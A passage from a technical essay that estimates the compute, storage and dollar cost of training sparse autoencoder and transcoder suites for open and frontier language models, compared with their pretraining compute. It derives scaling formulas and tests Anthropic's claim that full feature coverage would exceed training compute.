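Running all five base models once over 8 billion tokens takes 7 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.4% of the dictionary training compute. McDougall and colleagues also fine-tuned a few dictionaries end to end, which means sending the error signal back through the language model. This takes far more compute per token than a forward pass, but the phase was short. They also experimented with BatchTopK autoencoders that they did not release, and presumably had other tuning runs and failed runs. They did not publish the size of any of these runs.

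Under these assumptions, with 32-bit storage and dense kernels, Google's released single-layer dictionaries used an estimated amount of compute equal to about 5% to 9% of the model family's pretraining compute.

### Other full-model suites from 2026

The same method works for *Qwen-Scope*, which covers the residual stream at every layer of seven models. Its description of training gives no token budget, so the estimate is per billion tokens. Summing 12dW over all 544 dictionaries gives about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP per billion tokens. Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers and 81,920 latents per dictionary, accounts for the largest share, 42%.

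Dictionary training takes a very small share of a model's pretraining compute. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers with two dictionaries of 65,536 latents at each, and training them all takes 2.3 × 10^20 FLOP per billion tokens. The Qwen team pretrained the model on about 36 trillion tokens, so each billion tokens of dictionary training takes about 0.013% of pretraining compute. Llama Scope's share per billion tokens is eleven times as high, because it covers four sites instead of one and the Llama model had less than half as many pretraining tokens. With 8 billion tokens per dictionary, covering Qwen3-8B would take 0.1% of its pretraining compute.

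The ratio is higher for the mixture-of-experts models. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token, which keeps its pretraining compute low. Training its dictionaries takes about 0.03% of that compute for every billion training tokens. *Qwen-Scope* also used an objective to prevent dead latents, which may have added about 10% to the dictionary compute, as it did for Gao and colleagues. Sparse kernels could cut the dictionary compute about fivefold, since the dictionaries are all TopK.

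OpenMOSS has meanwhile moved to a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, for the suite it calls Llama Scope 2. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* (2026) dates the suite to April 2026. OpenMOSS combines transcoders for the MLPs with LORSA dictionaries for attention (Neuronpedia, *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, 2026). One transcoder with 16,384 latents at each of the model's 28 layers would take 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP per billion tokens. The LORSA dictionaries need a separate count because they also model how attention moves information between tokens, which 12dW doesn't cover.

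A much smaller project does publish its token budget. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* has one residual-width dictionary of 40,960 latents for each of the 64 layers of Qwen3.8-27B. Each dictionary trained on 110 million tokens of coding text, less than a seventieth of Gemma Scope's usual 8 billion. Dictionary training takes

12 × 5,120 × 40,960 × 64 × (1.1 × 10^8) ≈ 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP

That is about 10 hours on one H100 at 50% utilisation. A single forward pass of the model over the same text adds 3 hours, so the whole suite could cost about $40 at $3 an hour. If the developer ran the full model separately for each layer, the passes alone would take 213 hours and raise the cost to about $670. The cost is low, but the suite serves only to select latents for training a small model that drafts code for the larger one. Depending on the layer, the dictionaries leave 6% to 23% of the variation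 in the activations unexplained.

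## How the compute ratio changes with model width, depth and dictionary size

In the estimates so far, covering a model takes from about 0.1% of its pretraining compute (Qwen3-8B, at 8 billion tokens per dictionary) to 65% (Gemma 3 1B). A short formula accounts for most of that spread and gives the separate effects of model width, depth and dictionary size.

### Deriving the ratio

Take a model with L layers and width d. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted the weights in a standard transformer layer. Attention has four matrices of d × d, which makes 4d². The MLP has one matrix that expands the vector to length 4d and another that shrinks it back, which makes 8d². Leaving out the embedding table, the model has

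N ≈ 12Ld² parameters

A suite has one dictionary for each of s sites and r sparsity settings in every layer. Each dictionary has 2dW weights, which is 2Ed² in terms of the expansion factor E = W/d. The whole suite therefore has 2srELd² weights, and dividing by the model's parameters gives

suite weights ÷ model parameters ≈ srE/6

Under the 12dW count, dictionaries and language models both take 6 FLOP per weight for each training token. The compute ratio is then the ratio of weights times the ratio of tokens:

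compute ratio ≈ (srE/6) × (T/D)

If a suite has several widths with different token budgets, E × T becomes a sum over the widths.

For example, a model might have 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and be pretrained on 10 trillion tokens. Its suite has three sites and a transcoder (s = 4), one sparsity setting, and 131,072 latents per dictionary, so E is 32. The suite has about 21 times as many weights as the model (4 × 32/6). If each dictionary trains on 10 billion tokens, the compute ratio is only 2.1%, because T/D is 1/1,000.

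T/D is that small because developers now pretrain their models on so many tokens. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, and with that D the same suite would take 71% of pretraining compute. The compute-optimal number of tokens is the number that gives the best model for a fixed amount of compute. *Gemma 2* describes 500 billion tokens as ten times that number for a 2B model, and Google trained Gemma 2 2B on 2 trillion, or 40 times that number. Gemma Scope's regular grid took about 20% as much compute as pretraining this model. If Google had used the compute-optimal number of tokens, the same dictionaries would have taken nearly eight times as much compute as pretraining.

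A single shared forward pass over T tokens takes T/(3D) of pretraining compute, so it adds a fraction 2/(srE) to the dictionary training compute. This fraction is 1.6% in the example and doesn't depend on model size. Sparse kernels cut the dictionary compute from 12dW to about 2dW, which divides the compute ratio by nearly six.

### What happens when each dimension doubles

The compute ratio does not depend on the number of layers, L, because a model with twice as many layers needs twice as many dictionaries and twice as much pretraining compute.

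The effect of d depends on how the developer chooses W. The table starts from the 2.1% example and doubles one quantity at a time, keeping pretraining at 10 trillion tokens. The last column doubles the number of latents per dictionary without changing the model.

| Rule for choosing latents and tokens | Ratio grows as | Double d | Double L | Double W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expansion factor, fixed tokens | E | 2.1% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
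| Fixed dictionary width, fixed tokens | W/d | 1.1% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Latents in proportion to model parameters, fixed tokens | L × d | 4.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Fixed dictionary width, tokens in proportion to W | W²/d | 1.1% | 2.1% | 8.5% |
| Fixed expansion factor, tokens in proportion to W | E² × d | 4.3% | 2.1% | 8.5% |
| Latents in proportion to parameters, tokens in proportion to W | L² × d³ | 17% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

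With a fixed expansion factor E, d cancels from the ratio as well as L, because each dictionary has 2Ed² weights and each model layer has 12d². *Qwen-Scope* uses E = 16 for all five of its dense models and trains one dictionary per layer at each of two sparsity settings. The formula therefore predicts that the dictionaries have 5.3 times as many parameters as the model at every size. When calculated from the parameter counts in the models' names, the actual ratio varies only from 3.2 to 4.8, even though the largest model has 16 times as many parameters as the smallest.

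With a fixed dictionary width, the compute ratio falls as 1/d, where d is the model width, because the number of weights grows in proportion to d in a dictionary and d² in a model layer. Gemma Scope 2 uses dictionaries of 16,384 and 262,144 latents for every model from 270M to 27B. The larger dictionary has 410 times as many latents as the activations have dimensions in the smallest model, and 49 times as many in the largest. Larger models therefore need less dictionary compute relative to their own, but only because their dictionaries have fewer latents per activation dimension.

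That advantage disappears under the third rule in the table. Gao and colleagues found that, with the number of active latents fixed, larger models needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error. If W grows in proportion to 12Ld², then E and the compute ratio both grow in proportion to L × d. Doubling both the depth and the width of the model then multiplies the model's size and each dictionary's width by eight, and the compute ratio by four.

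This rule applies to the number of latents in each dictionary. If only the suite's total number of latents has to grow in proportion to model size, extra layers provide some of that growth because they add dictionaries. W then needs to grow only as d², and the ratio grows as d, regardless of depth. Which version is right depends partly on how many concepts the dictionaries at different layers share. Neighbouring layers often represent the same concept, so the total number of latents in a suite overstates the number of distinct concepts it covers.

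### How tokens grow with dictionary width

Doubling W doubles the ratio if the token budget stays fixed, and quadruples it if the budget doubles too. Measured results fall between these cases. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries until their reconstruction error stopped improving by more than a small margin. The number of tokens this took grew roughly as W^0.6 for GPT-2 small and W^0.65 for GPT-4. At these rates, doubling W would require about 1.5 times as many tokens and 3.0 to 3.1 times as much compute, raising the ratio in the example from 2.1% to between 6.5% and 6.7%.

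Gao and colleagues point out that this growth can't continue indefinitely. If tokens grow more slowly than latents, the number of tokens each latent has to learn from falls toward zero as the dictionary widens. At some width, the token budget would have to grow at least nearly in proportion to W. Their fit is also quite noisy, especially for GPT-4, because they tried only a few learning rates and the token budget depends on the learning rate.

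In Gemma Scope the budget grew even more slowly, roughly as the cube root of W, since it rose fourfold over a 64-fold range of widths. At that rate, doubling W multiplies the compute by about 2.5.

### Two models of the same size

Depth and width cancel only in some cases, so two models with the same number of parameters can need very different amounts of dictionary training. Kaplan and colleagues compared a 6-layer model of width 4,288 with a 48-layer model of width 1,600. The formula gives them 1.3 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the shallow model's loss was within 3% of the deep one's.

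With a fixed expansion factor, the shallow and deep models have equal compute ratios. With a fixed dictionary width, the number of weights in the suite is proportional to L × d, which is 25,728 for the shallow model and 76,800 for the deep one. Covering the deep model therefore takes about three times as much compute, and its compute ratio is 2.7 times as high, in line with the 1/d rule.

### Where depth does not cancel

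Dictionaries that span several layers are an exception. A cross-layer transcoder with E × d latents per layer has Ed²(L + L(L + 1)/2) weights, so its ratio to the model's parameters is

E(L + 3)/24

A separate transcoder for each layer gives a ratio of E/6. The cross-layer version therefore has (L + 3)/4 times as many weights as the separate transcoders combined, which is almost nine times as many for a 32-layer model and almost 17 times for a 64-layer one. With ordinary matrix kernels, the compute ratio rises by the same factor.

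With the sparse kernels that McDougall and colleagues used, the compute for these dictionaries grows roughly in proportion to the model's depth L, so L again approximately cancels from the compute ratio. The kernels don't reduce the number of weights, and the developers split the decoders across many devices to fit them in memory.

### Testing the formula on published suites

The table compares the short formula with the full counts from the earlier estimates. The Gemma Scope rows cover only the regular grid, with five sparsity settings. The token budgets for Llama Scope come from its replication script, and the Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen rows use an assumed 8 billion tokens per dictionary.

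| Model | Short formula | Full count | Parameters ÷ 12Ld² | Mean vector length ÷ d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.26% | 0.21% | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.12% | 0.10% | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32% | 20% | 1.58 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.7% | 7.1% | 1.43 | 1.05 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 97% | 35% | 3.03 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 161% | 65% | 2.42 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 36% | 24% | 1.45 | 0.96 |
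| Gemma 3 12B | 8.1% | 5.9% | 1.39 | 1.01 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.9% | 3.7% | 1.26 | 0.95 |

The formula always overestimates the full count. Its result is a fifth to a third too high for most of the larger models and more than double the full count for the two smallest. Dividing the result by the fourth column and multiplying by the fifth gives the full count, apart from rounding.

Most of the error comes from the model's parameter count. The formula 12Ld² leaves out embedding parameters, which matter most in small models. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 302 million embedding parameters for the 1B model, or 30% of its total. In the 27B model, the share is 5%. The 270M model has a vocabulary of 262,144 and a width of 640 (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026), which gives 168 million embedding parameters, or 63% of its total.

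Conventions differ on whether to count embedding parameters. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that Kaplan and colleagues excluded them, whereas DeepMind's Chinchilla study of compute-optimal training included them. For the 270M model, the choice changes the compute ratio from 35% to about 95%. Including them is more accurate for Gemma because it reuses the embedding table to predict the next token.

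The layers are also larger than the formula assumes. Gemma's MLPs have three matrices instead of two, and the third controls how much of each expanded entry passes through. In Gemma 2 9B, each matrix has 4d² weights, so the MLP has 12d² instead of 8d². Attention has slightly fewer weights than the standard 4d², because pairs of heads share some of their matrices. The whole layer has 15.4d² weights.

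Other models have even wider MLPs. Each of the three MLP matrices has 6d² weights in Gemma 3 1B and 8d² in Gemma 2 27B. A layer of the 27B model has 26.7d² weights in total. The formula gives the 27B model 11.7 billion parameters instead of 27.2 billion, so it would overestimate the compute ratio of a full suite by more than a factor of two.

Attention outputs cause a smaller error because their length can differ from d. In Gemma 3 270M, their length is 1,024 and the model width is 640, which raises the compute for the whole suite by 12%. For the other models in the table, the effect is at most 5% in either direction.

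Neither column of estimates includes the compute used to compare tokens in attention during pretraining. Kaplan and colleagues treat it as negligible when d is much larger than a twelfth of the context length. Google pretrained Gemma 3 on sequences of about 32,000 tokens. A twelfth of that is about 2,700, more than twice the width of the 1B model. Most Gemma 3 layers attend only to a short window of preceding tokens, which limits the extra compute. If documents filled the sequences, the comparisons would add roughly 7% to pretraining compute for the 27B model and 16% for the 1B. The 1B model's ratio would then be about 56% instead of 65%.

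### Why the 1/d rule fits real model families poorly

Gemma Scope 2 should be a good test of the 1/d rule, because its dictionary widths are the same for every model. From the 1B model to the 27B model, d grows by a factor of 4.7, but the compute ratio falls by a factor of more than 17.

The main reason is that Google pretrained the 27B model on seven times as many tokens, while the estimate uses the same T for both. Together, the longer pretraining and greater width would reduce the ratio 33-fold. The 1B model's large embedding table and wide MLPs offset almost half of that, because they raise its pretraining compute above the estimate based on 12Ld².

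The 270M model has the smallest d, so it should have the highest ratio. Its ratio is lower than this pattern predicts because its pretraining was unusually long for its size, at about 22,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 2,000 for the 1B model and about 500 for the 27B.

Pretraining length also explains most of the difference between the two Gemma 2 models in Gemma Scope. The 9B model's grid has about 20% more training per unit of model width (the sum of E × T) than the 2B model's, but the 9B model was pretrained on four times as many tokens, so its ratio is lower. Comparing models therefore requires D for each one, because ranking them by parameter count alone can give the wrong order.

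### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP in a layer with many smaller networks, called experts. *Eigenvectors of Experts are Training-free Non-collapsing Routers* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a gating step scores the experts for each input and runs only the few with the highest scores. The model's total parameter count includes every expert, but pretraining compute depends only on the active parameters, meaning those a token passes through. The correction to the formula is

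compute ratio = (suite weights ÷ active parameters) × (T/D)

Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers, a width of 2,048, and two residual-stream dictionaries at each layer, one with 32,768 latents and one with 131,072. Together the dictionaries have 32 billion weights, about the same as the model's total parameter count but 11 times its roughly 3 billion active parameters. Using all 30 billion parameters in the denominator would lower the earlier estimate from 0.03% of pretraining compute per billion tokens to 0.003%, which is ten times too low. The error can be larger in other models. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* lists DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, so the same mistake would make the estimate 18 times too low.

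The short formula works reasonably well here without correction. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, 12Ld² is 2.4 billion, much closer to the number of active parameters than to the total. This is partly luck, since a developer can choose the size and number of active experts independently of d.

Adding experts doesn't add sites, because the layer combines the active experts' outputs into a single weighted sum, and a dictionary at the MLP output takes that one vector as input. Doubling the number of experts while keeping the number of active ones fixed changes neither the suite nor its compute ratio. Giving each expert's output its own dictionary would make the number of sites grow with the number of experts, but none of the suites above include such dictionaries.

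The total parameter count could still matter through W. A model with more experts may represent more concepts, even if each token uses few of them. If the number of latents has to grow with total parameters instead of active ones, the ratio rises by a further factor of total ÷ active, about ten for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The Qwen Team gave its mixture-of-experts models an extra set of dictionaries with an expansion factor of 64, four times the factor for its dense models, to capture finer detail. That choice reflects what the developers expected to need and doesn't establish a scaling rule.

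### Storage has no denominator

With b bytes per number and a vector of length d at every site, the earlier formula for the activation store becomes

store = s × L × d × b × T

Neither depth nor width cancels here, because there is no pretraining compute to divide by. The next table uses the 2.1% example again, with 16-bit activations and dictionary weights.

| Change to the example | Compute ratio | Activation store | Dictionary weights |
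|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 10.5 PB | 0.27 TB |
| Double L | 2.1% | 21 PB | 0.55 TB |
| Double d, fixed expansion factor | 2.1% | 21 PB | 1.1 TB |
| Double d, fixed dictionary width | 1.1% | 21 PB | 0.55 TB |
| Double W | 4.3% | 10.5 PB | 0.55 TB |
| Double T | 4.3% | 21 PB | 0.27 TB |

A larger model needs more disk space even if the compute ratio stays at 2.1%, but the activation store grows more slowly than the model. Doubling both L and d makes the model eight times as large and the store four times as large. Similarly, Gemma 3 27B has 100 times as many parameters as Gemma 3 270M, but saving one token's activations takes only 24 times as much space.

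Model width d and depth L also affect whether it is cheaper to store activations or regenerate them. For a single site, storage grows with d and a forward pass grows with Ld², so storage becomes cheaper relative to regeneration as L × d increases. At the prices used earlier, storing 8 billion 32-bit activations from one site of Gemma 2 9B for 10 days costs 2.8 times as much as another forward pass. For Gemma 3 27B, storage costs about $1,050 and the forward pass about $730, a ratio of 1.4. The two costs would be equal for a dense model with about 50 billion parameters.

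### When dictionary width affects storage

The size of the store doesn't depend on W as long as the developer saves every activation used in training. If the developer instead saves a smaller set and trains on it repeatedly, the minimum size of that set does depend on W. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) varied the number of training tokens separately from the number of different activations among them. They trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with four widths, three token budgets and eight sizes of stored set, repeating the smallest sets 128 times.

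Reconstruction improved quickly as the stored set grew and then levelled off. With 1.28 billion training tokens, a dictionary with 16,384 latents needed 20 million different activations to come within half a percentage point of the best explained variance (the share of the activations' variance that the dictionary reproduces). The requirement stayed at about 1,200 activations per latent at every width, reaching 160 million for 131,072 latents.

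Linear growth is only an approximate reading of these results. Each tested set was twice the size of the previous one, so the true threshold could be as little as half the reported size. Over the eightfold range of widths, the requirement could have grown by a factor of between 4 and 16, an exponent between 0.67 and 1.33. Each result also comes from a single training run. The fitted curve supports the direction of the trend, since doubling W reduced the number of useful repeats by about 31%.

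If the requirement is 1,200 activations per latent, T drops out of the storage formula and W takes its place:

store ≈ 1,200 × W × s × L × d × b

In the example, this reduces the store from 10.5 PB to about 170 TB. Doubling W now doubles the store. With a fixed expansion factor, W is proportional to d, so the store grows as Ld², at the same rate as the model's parameters.

The 170 TB figure extrapolates beyond the tests by Koriagin and colleagues, who trained on at most 1.28 billion tokens, compared with 10 billion in the example, and only on the residual stream. When training increased from 640 million to 1.28 billion tokens, the requirement stayed the same for the three narrower widths but doubled from 80 million to 160 million for 131,072 latents, where it could rise again with longer training.

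Reusing activations reduces the number of forward passes but leaves the main part of the compute ratio unchanged, because a dictionary uses the same FLOP on a repeated activation as on a new one. In the example, those passes took only 1.6% as much compute as dictionary training, so an activation set one-sixtieth the size would save a great deal of disk space but almost no compute.

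## What covering a frontier model would cost

For most of the open models above, training a full suite takes well under half as much compute as pretraining the model. In 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team thought that finding every concept in every layer of their own model would take more compute than training it. Both can be true, because the open suites mostly use dictionaries with between 16,000 and 260,000 latents, and a large model may represent far more concepts than that. The compute required therefore depends mainly on how many latents it takes to cover a large model.

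### One layer of Claude 3 Sonnet

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. It counted latents as dead if they never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Latents | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
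| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

With ordinary matrix kernels, a dead latent takes as much compute to train as a live one. The widest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the narrowest but only 11 times as many live ones, so it used nearly three times as much compute per live latent on each training token. All three dictionaries had fewer than 300 latents active on an average token and explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

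To decide how long to train the widest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues first trained many smaller ones with different numbers of latents and training steps. For each compute budget, they looked for the combination with the lowest training loss, which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active latents. As the budget increased, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. Compute is proportional to the product of the two, so 100 times the compute would allow 10 times as many latents if both grew at the same rate, and slightly more because latents grew faster. Templeton and colleagues warn that this trend may change at higher budgets.

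### Missing boroughs and rare concepts

Even the widest dictionary missed concepts that the model could write about. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

They tested for a concept by giving the model a prompt that mentioned it and taking the five latents that activated most strongly on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether any explanation specifically described the concept. A concept that fails this test may still be present in the reconstruction. The dictionary could represent New York City, for example, by combining a latent for large cities that aren't capitals with one for places in New York state.

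Rarity explained much of what was missing. Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the training data. Common concepts nearly always had a latent and rare ones usually didn't. For each dictionary, the chance of having a latent passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. With 12 million live latents, that is about once in every 12 million tokens.

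By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents. Templeton and colleagues add that if training requires a fixed number of examples of each concept, the number of training tokens must grow in proportion to the number of latents, so compute grows with the square of the number of latents. If the proportion of dead latents stayed the same, going from 12 million live latents to a billion would take about 85 times as many latents and training tokens, and about 7,000 times as much compute.

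The rule comes from only three dictionaries on one layer, and from concepts named by a single unambiguous word. Templeton and colleagues also couldn't tell whether what matters is how often a concept appears in the model's training data or in the dictionary's, since the two frequencies were very similar. If it's the dictionary's, a developer could find some rare concepts with fewer resources by training the dictionary on text that mentions them more often.

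The number of concepts to find may also not be fixed. A single latent for San Francisco in the narrowest dictionary corresponds to two latents in the middle one and eleven in the widest, each more specific. Some of the added latents therefore divide concepts that a smaller dictionary already had. The rest represent new concepts, such as a group of earthquake latents in the two wider dictionaries that has no counterpart in the narrowest.

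### The claim about every layer

In their discussion of limitations, Templeton and colleagues say they have probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than Claude 3 Sonnet contains (they use "feature" for both a latent and the concept it represents). They think finding all of them, in all layers, would take "much more compute than the total compute needed to train the underlying models".

"Scaling Monosemanticity" gives no calculation for this claim. The team also says it has no estimate of how many features exist, no way of knowing when it has found them all, and some doubt about whether "all the features" is the right way to think about the problem. The claim is an informed judgement by people who knew the model's size and the cost of the three dictionaries, neither of which outside readers know.

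Templeton and colleagues concluded that the field needed much more efficient algorithms. They suggested learning rare features from less data and using less compute per latent, for example with a mixture-of-experts dictionary that runs only some of its latents for each token.

OpenAI soon reduced the waste from dead latents. When Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary with 16 million latents on GPT-4, only 7% were dead by the same 10-million-token test. That left about 15.6 million live latents, more than in Anthropic's widest dictionary, which has twice as many latents in total. Gao and colleagues credit the extra training objective that revives dead latents and the choice to start training with each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction. With 7% dead, Anthropic would have needed about 12.6 million latents to get 12 million live ones, or 38% of the number it trained.

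### What one GPT-4 dictionary took

OpenAI trained its dictionary on 40 billion tokens, or about 2,400 per latent. The reconstruction error was still falling when training ended, and Gao and colleagues say they lacked the compute to continue.

GPT-4's dimensions are secret, so the share of pretraining compute has to be a rough estimate. If its activation vectors were as long as GPT-3's, which have 12,288 numbers, the dense count for this dictionary would be

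12 × 12,288 × (1.68 × 10^7) × (4 × 10^10) ≈ 9.9 × 10^22 FLOP

Epoch AI has estimated GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the dense count for the dictionary would be 0.5% of that. OpenAI used sparse kernels, which cut the arithmetic to about 0.08% of GPT-4's training compute. One such dictionary at each of 100 layers would take about 8% with sparse kernels or 50% without them. These figures cover one site per layer and one sparsity setting, and doubling the assumed vector length would double them.

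Gao and colleagues also report that when they replaced GPT-4's activations at that layer with the dictionary's reconstructions, the model's predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The 10% figure measures the quality of the reconstructions, not the compute needed to train the dictionary.

Gao and colleagues also had to reduce the time lost to communication between chips, so they split the dictionary across 512 parts and used batches of 131,072 tokens, 32 times as large as Gemma Scope's. They say a naive implementation could be ten times slower than theirs at the largest scales, a difference that a FLOP count doesn't show.

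### Whether more latents would be enough

OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*, the announcement of this work, says that fully mapping the concepts in a frontier model may take billions or trillions of latents. The scaling law that Gao and colleagues fitted gives some idea of what such widths would achieve. It predicts the reconstruction error of a fully trained GPT-4 dictionary from its number of latents and the number active per token. With 128 active, it works out as

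error ≈ 2.14 × W^(−0.221) + 0.177

An error of 1 means that the dictionary does no better than predicting the average activation every time.

| Latents | Predicted error |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.28 |
| 16 million | 0.23 |
| 1 billion | 0.20 |
| 1 trillion | 0.18 |

The last two rows extrapolate far beyond the dictionaries used for the fit. If the fit holds at that scale, a dictionary with a trillion latents would still have an error of 0.18, because the constant term doesn't shrink as W grows. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, including noise that a sparse dictionary can't describe efficiently.

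Average error is also a poor guide to whether a dictionary has found rare concepts. A latent for one London borough is active on so few tokens that adding it barely changes the average. A developer who cares about reconstruction would see little reason to go beyond tens of millions of latents, while one who wants to detect a rare but dangerous concept might need many more. The claim that complete coverage takes more compute than pretraining applies to detecting rare concepts.

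### Every layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic later covered every layer of a production model, but with far fewer latents per layer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest was trained on about 16 billion tokens and had 30 million latents across all layers, fewer than the 34 million in the single-layer dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. If Haiku had 50 layers, that would average 600,000 latents per layer.

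The two totals measure different things because a cross-layer latent writes to many layers and can replace several similar latents in separate dictionaries. Cross-layer latents also cover only the MLPs, so the resulting graphs show what information attention moves between tokens but not why.

Ameisen and colleagues don't give the compute for Haiku, but to help others plan they estimate it for two open models:

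| Model | Latents, all layers | Tokens | Training FLOP | H100-hours | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10^20 | 210 | 1.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10^21 | 3,844 | 1.6% |

The last column shows their figures divided by the pretraining compute calculated earlier. Their estimates assume 50% utilisation, so the 9B run would cost about $11,500 at $3 an hour. Multiplying the number of weights in a cross-layer transcoder by 6 FLOP per token gives totals about 5% higher than theirs for both models, so they evidently used a dense count, which matches their remark that they had not implemented sparse kernels.

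The same count gives a formula for the Haiku run:

training compute ≈ 1.44 × 10^18 × d × (L + 3) FLOP

Anthropic hasn't published Haiku's width d or depth L. With the dimensions of Gemma 2 9B, the estimate would be about 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or half of that model's pretraining compute. Haiku may well be wider and deeper than Gemma 2 9B, which would raise the estimate, but its pretraining compute is also unknown and could be much larger than Gemma's.

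The investment didn't produce a complete replacement for the model's MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues tested a smaller 18-layer model, for which the largest cross-layer transcoder had 10 million latents. When they replaced all the MLPs with the transcoder's predictions, the most likely next token stayed the same for half of the prompts. They had used only prompts that the original model answered correctly but without great confidence.

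### Testing the claim on DeepSeek-V3

An open model makes it possible to calculate when a suite would take more compute than pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, with its 37 billion active parameters, has 61 layers and a width of 7,168, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Suppose that a developer trains one residual-stream dictionary with a million latents (1,048,576) at every layer, at one sparsity setting, on 16 billion tokens each. This takes

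12 × 7,168 × 1,048,576 × 61 × (1.6 × 10^10) ≈ 8.8 × 10^22 FLOP

or 2.7% of pretraining compute. The table repeats the calculation for wider dictionaries and larger token budgets.

| Latents per layer | Tokens per dictionary | Dense kernels | Sparse kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 16 billion | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| 34 million | 16 billion | 86% | 14% |
| 16 million | 40 billion | 107% | 18% |
| 34 million | 80 billion | 4.3 times | 71% |
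| 1 billion | 16 billion | 26 times | 4.3 times |
| 1 billion | 2.4 trillion | 3,800 times | 630 times |

In the third row, every layer has a dictionary like OpenAI's, and with dense kernels this suite already takes slightly more compute than pretraining. The fourth and sixth rows keep OpenAI's ratio of 2,400 tokens per latent. At that ratio, with sparse kernels, the suite takes more compute than pretraining once each layer has more than about 40 million latents.

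The fifth and sixth rows give different estimates for a billion latents, and which is better depends on how often a concept must appear in the training data for a dictionary to learn it. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens comes up only 16 times in the fifth row's 16 billion tokens, which is unlikely to be enough to learn it well, but 2,400 times in the sixth row's 2.4 trillion. If Templeton and colleagues are right about rarity, the number of tokens has to rise with the number of latents, and the true figure is closer to the sixth row.

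Anthropic's claim therefore holds for DeepSeek-V3 if covering the model means finding concepts as rare as one in a billion tokens. This is true whichever kernel is used, because even the lowest billion-latent estimate in the table is more than four times pretraining compute. The claim is far from true for dictionaries with a million latents.

Covering more sites would raise all these figures. DeepSeek-V3's attention output has 16,384 numbers, more than twice the model width, so adding attention and MLP outputs would multiply the compute by 4.3, instead of the 3 it would be if every site had the model's width. With a million latents at each of the three sites and five sparsity settings, the dense count would be 57% of pretraining compute.

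The million-latent suite for the residual stream would take about 49,000 H100-hours at 50% utilisation and cost roughly $150,000 at $3 an hour. The 34-million-latent suite in the second row would take 1.6 million H100-hours and cost $4.7 million. Each of its dictionaries has 481 billion weights and would need 7.7 TB of memory during training, the full memory of 97 H100s.

At 16 bits per number, the residual-stream activations for 16 billion tokens take up 14 PB, less than Google stored for Gemma Scope. For 2.4 trillion tokens they would take up about 2,100 PB. Running the model once over those 2.4 trillion tokens takes only 5% of pretraining compute, so a developer would do better to regenerate the activations than to store them all.

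### The estimate of 32 times pretraining

In an online discussion of Anthropic's paper, one commenter offered a simpler estimate, which they called naive. If the dictionaries expand the residual stream by a factor of 32 at every layer, training them should take 32 times as much compute as training the model. The commenter allowed that the factor might apply to memory instead of compute.

As an estimate of compute, the figure of 32 times is wrong for two reasons. The smaller error is treating the expansion factor as a ratio of weights. Dictionaries with an expansion factor of 32, one per layer, together have only about 5.3 (32/6) times as many weights as a standard model. The larger error is assuming that each dictionary trains on as many tokens as the model did. With 16 billion tokens per dictionary, the suite takes about 0.6% of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute, so the estimate is more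 than 5,000 times too high. To reach 32 times the pretraining compute, each dictionary would have to train on about 89 trillion tokens, six times as many as the model.

An expansion factor of 32 also gives far fewer latents than the dictionaries in question have. On DeepSeek-V3, it gives 229,000 latents per layer, while 34 million would require an expansion factor of about 4,700. The commenter's conclusion that covering all layers would take more compute than training could still be correct for very wide dictionaries, even though the calculation doesn't support it.

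### Denominators in 2026

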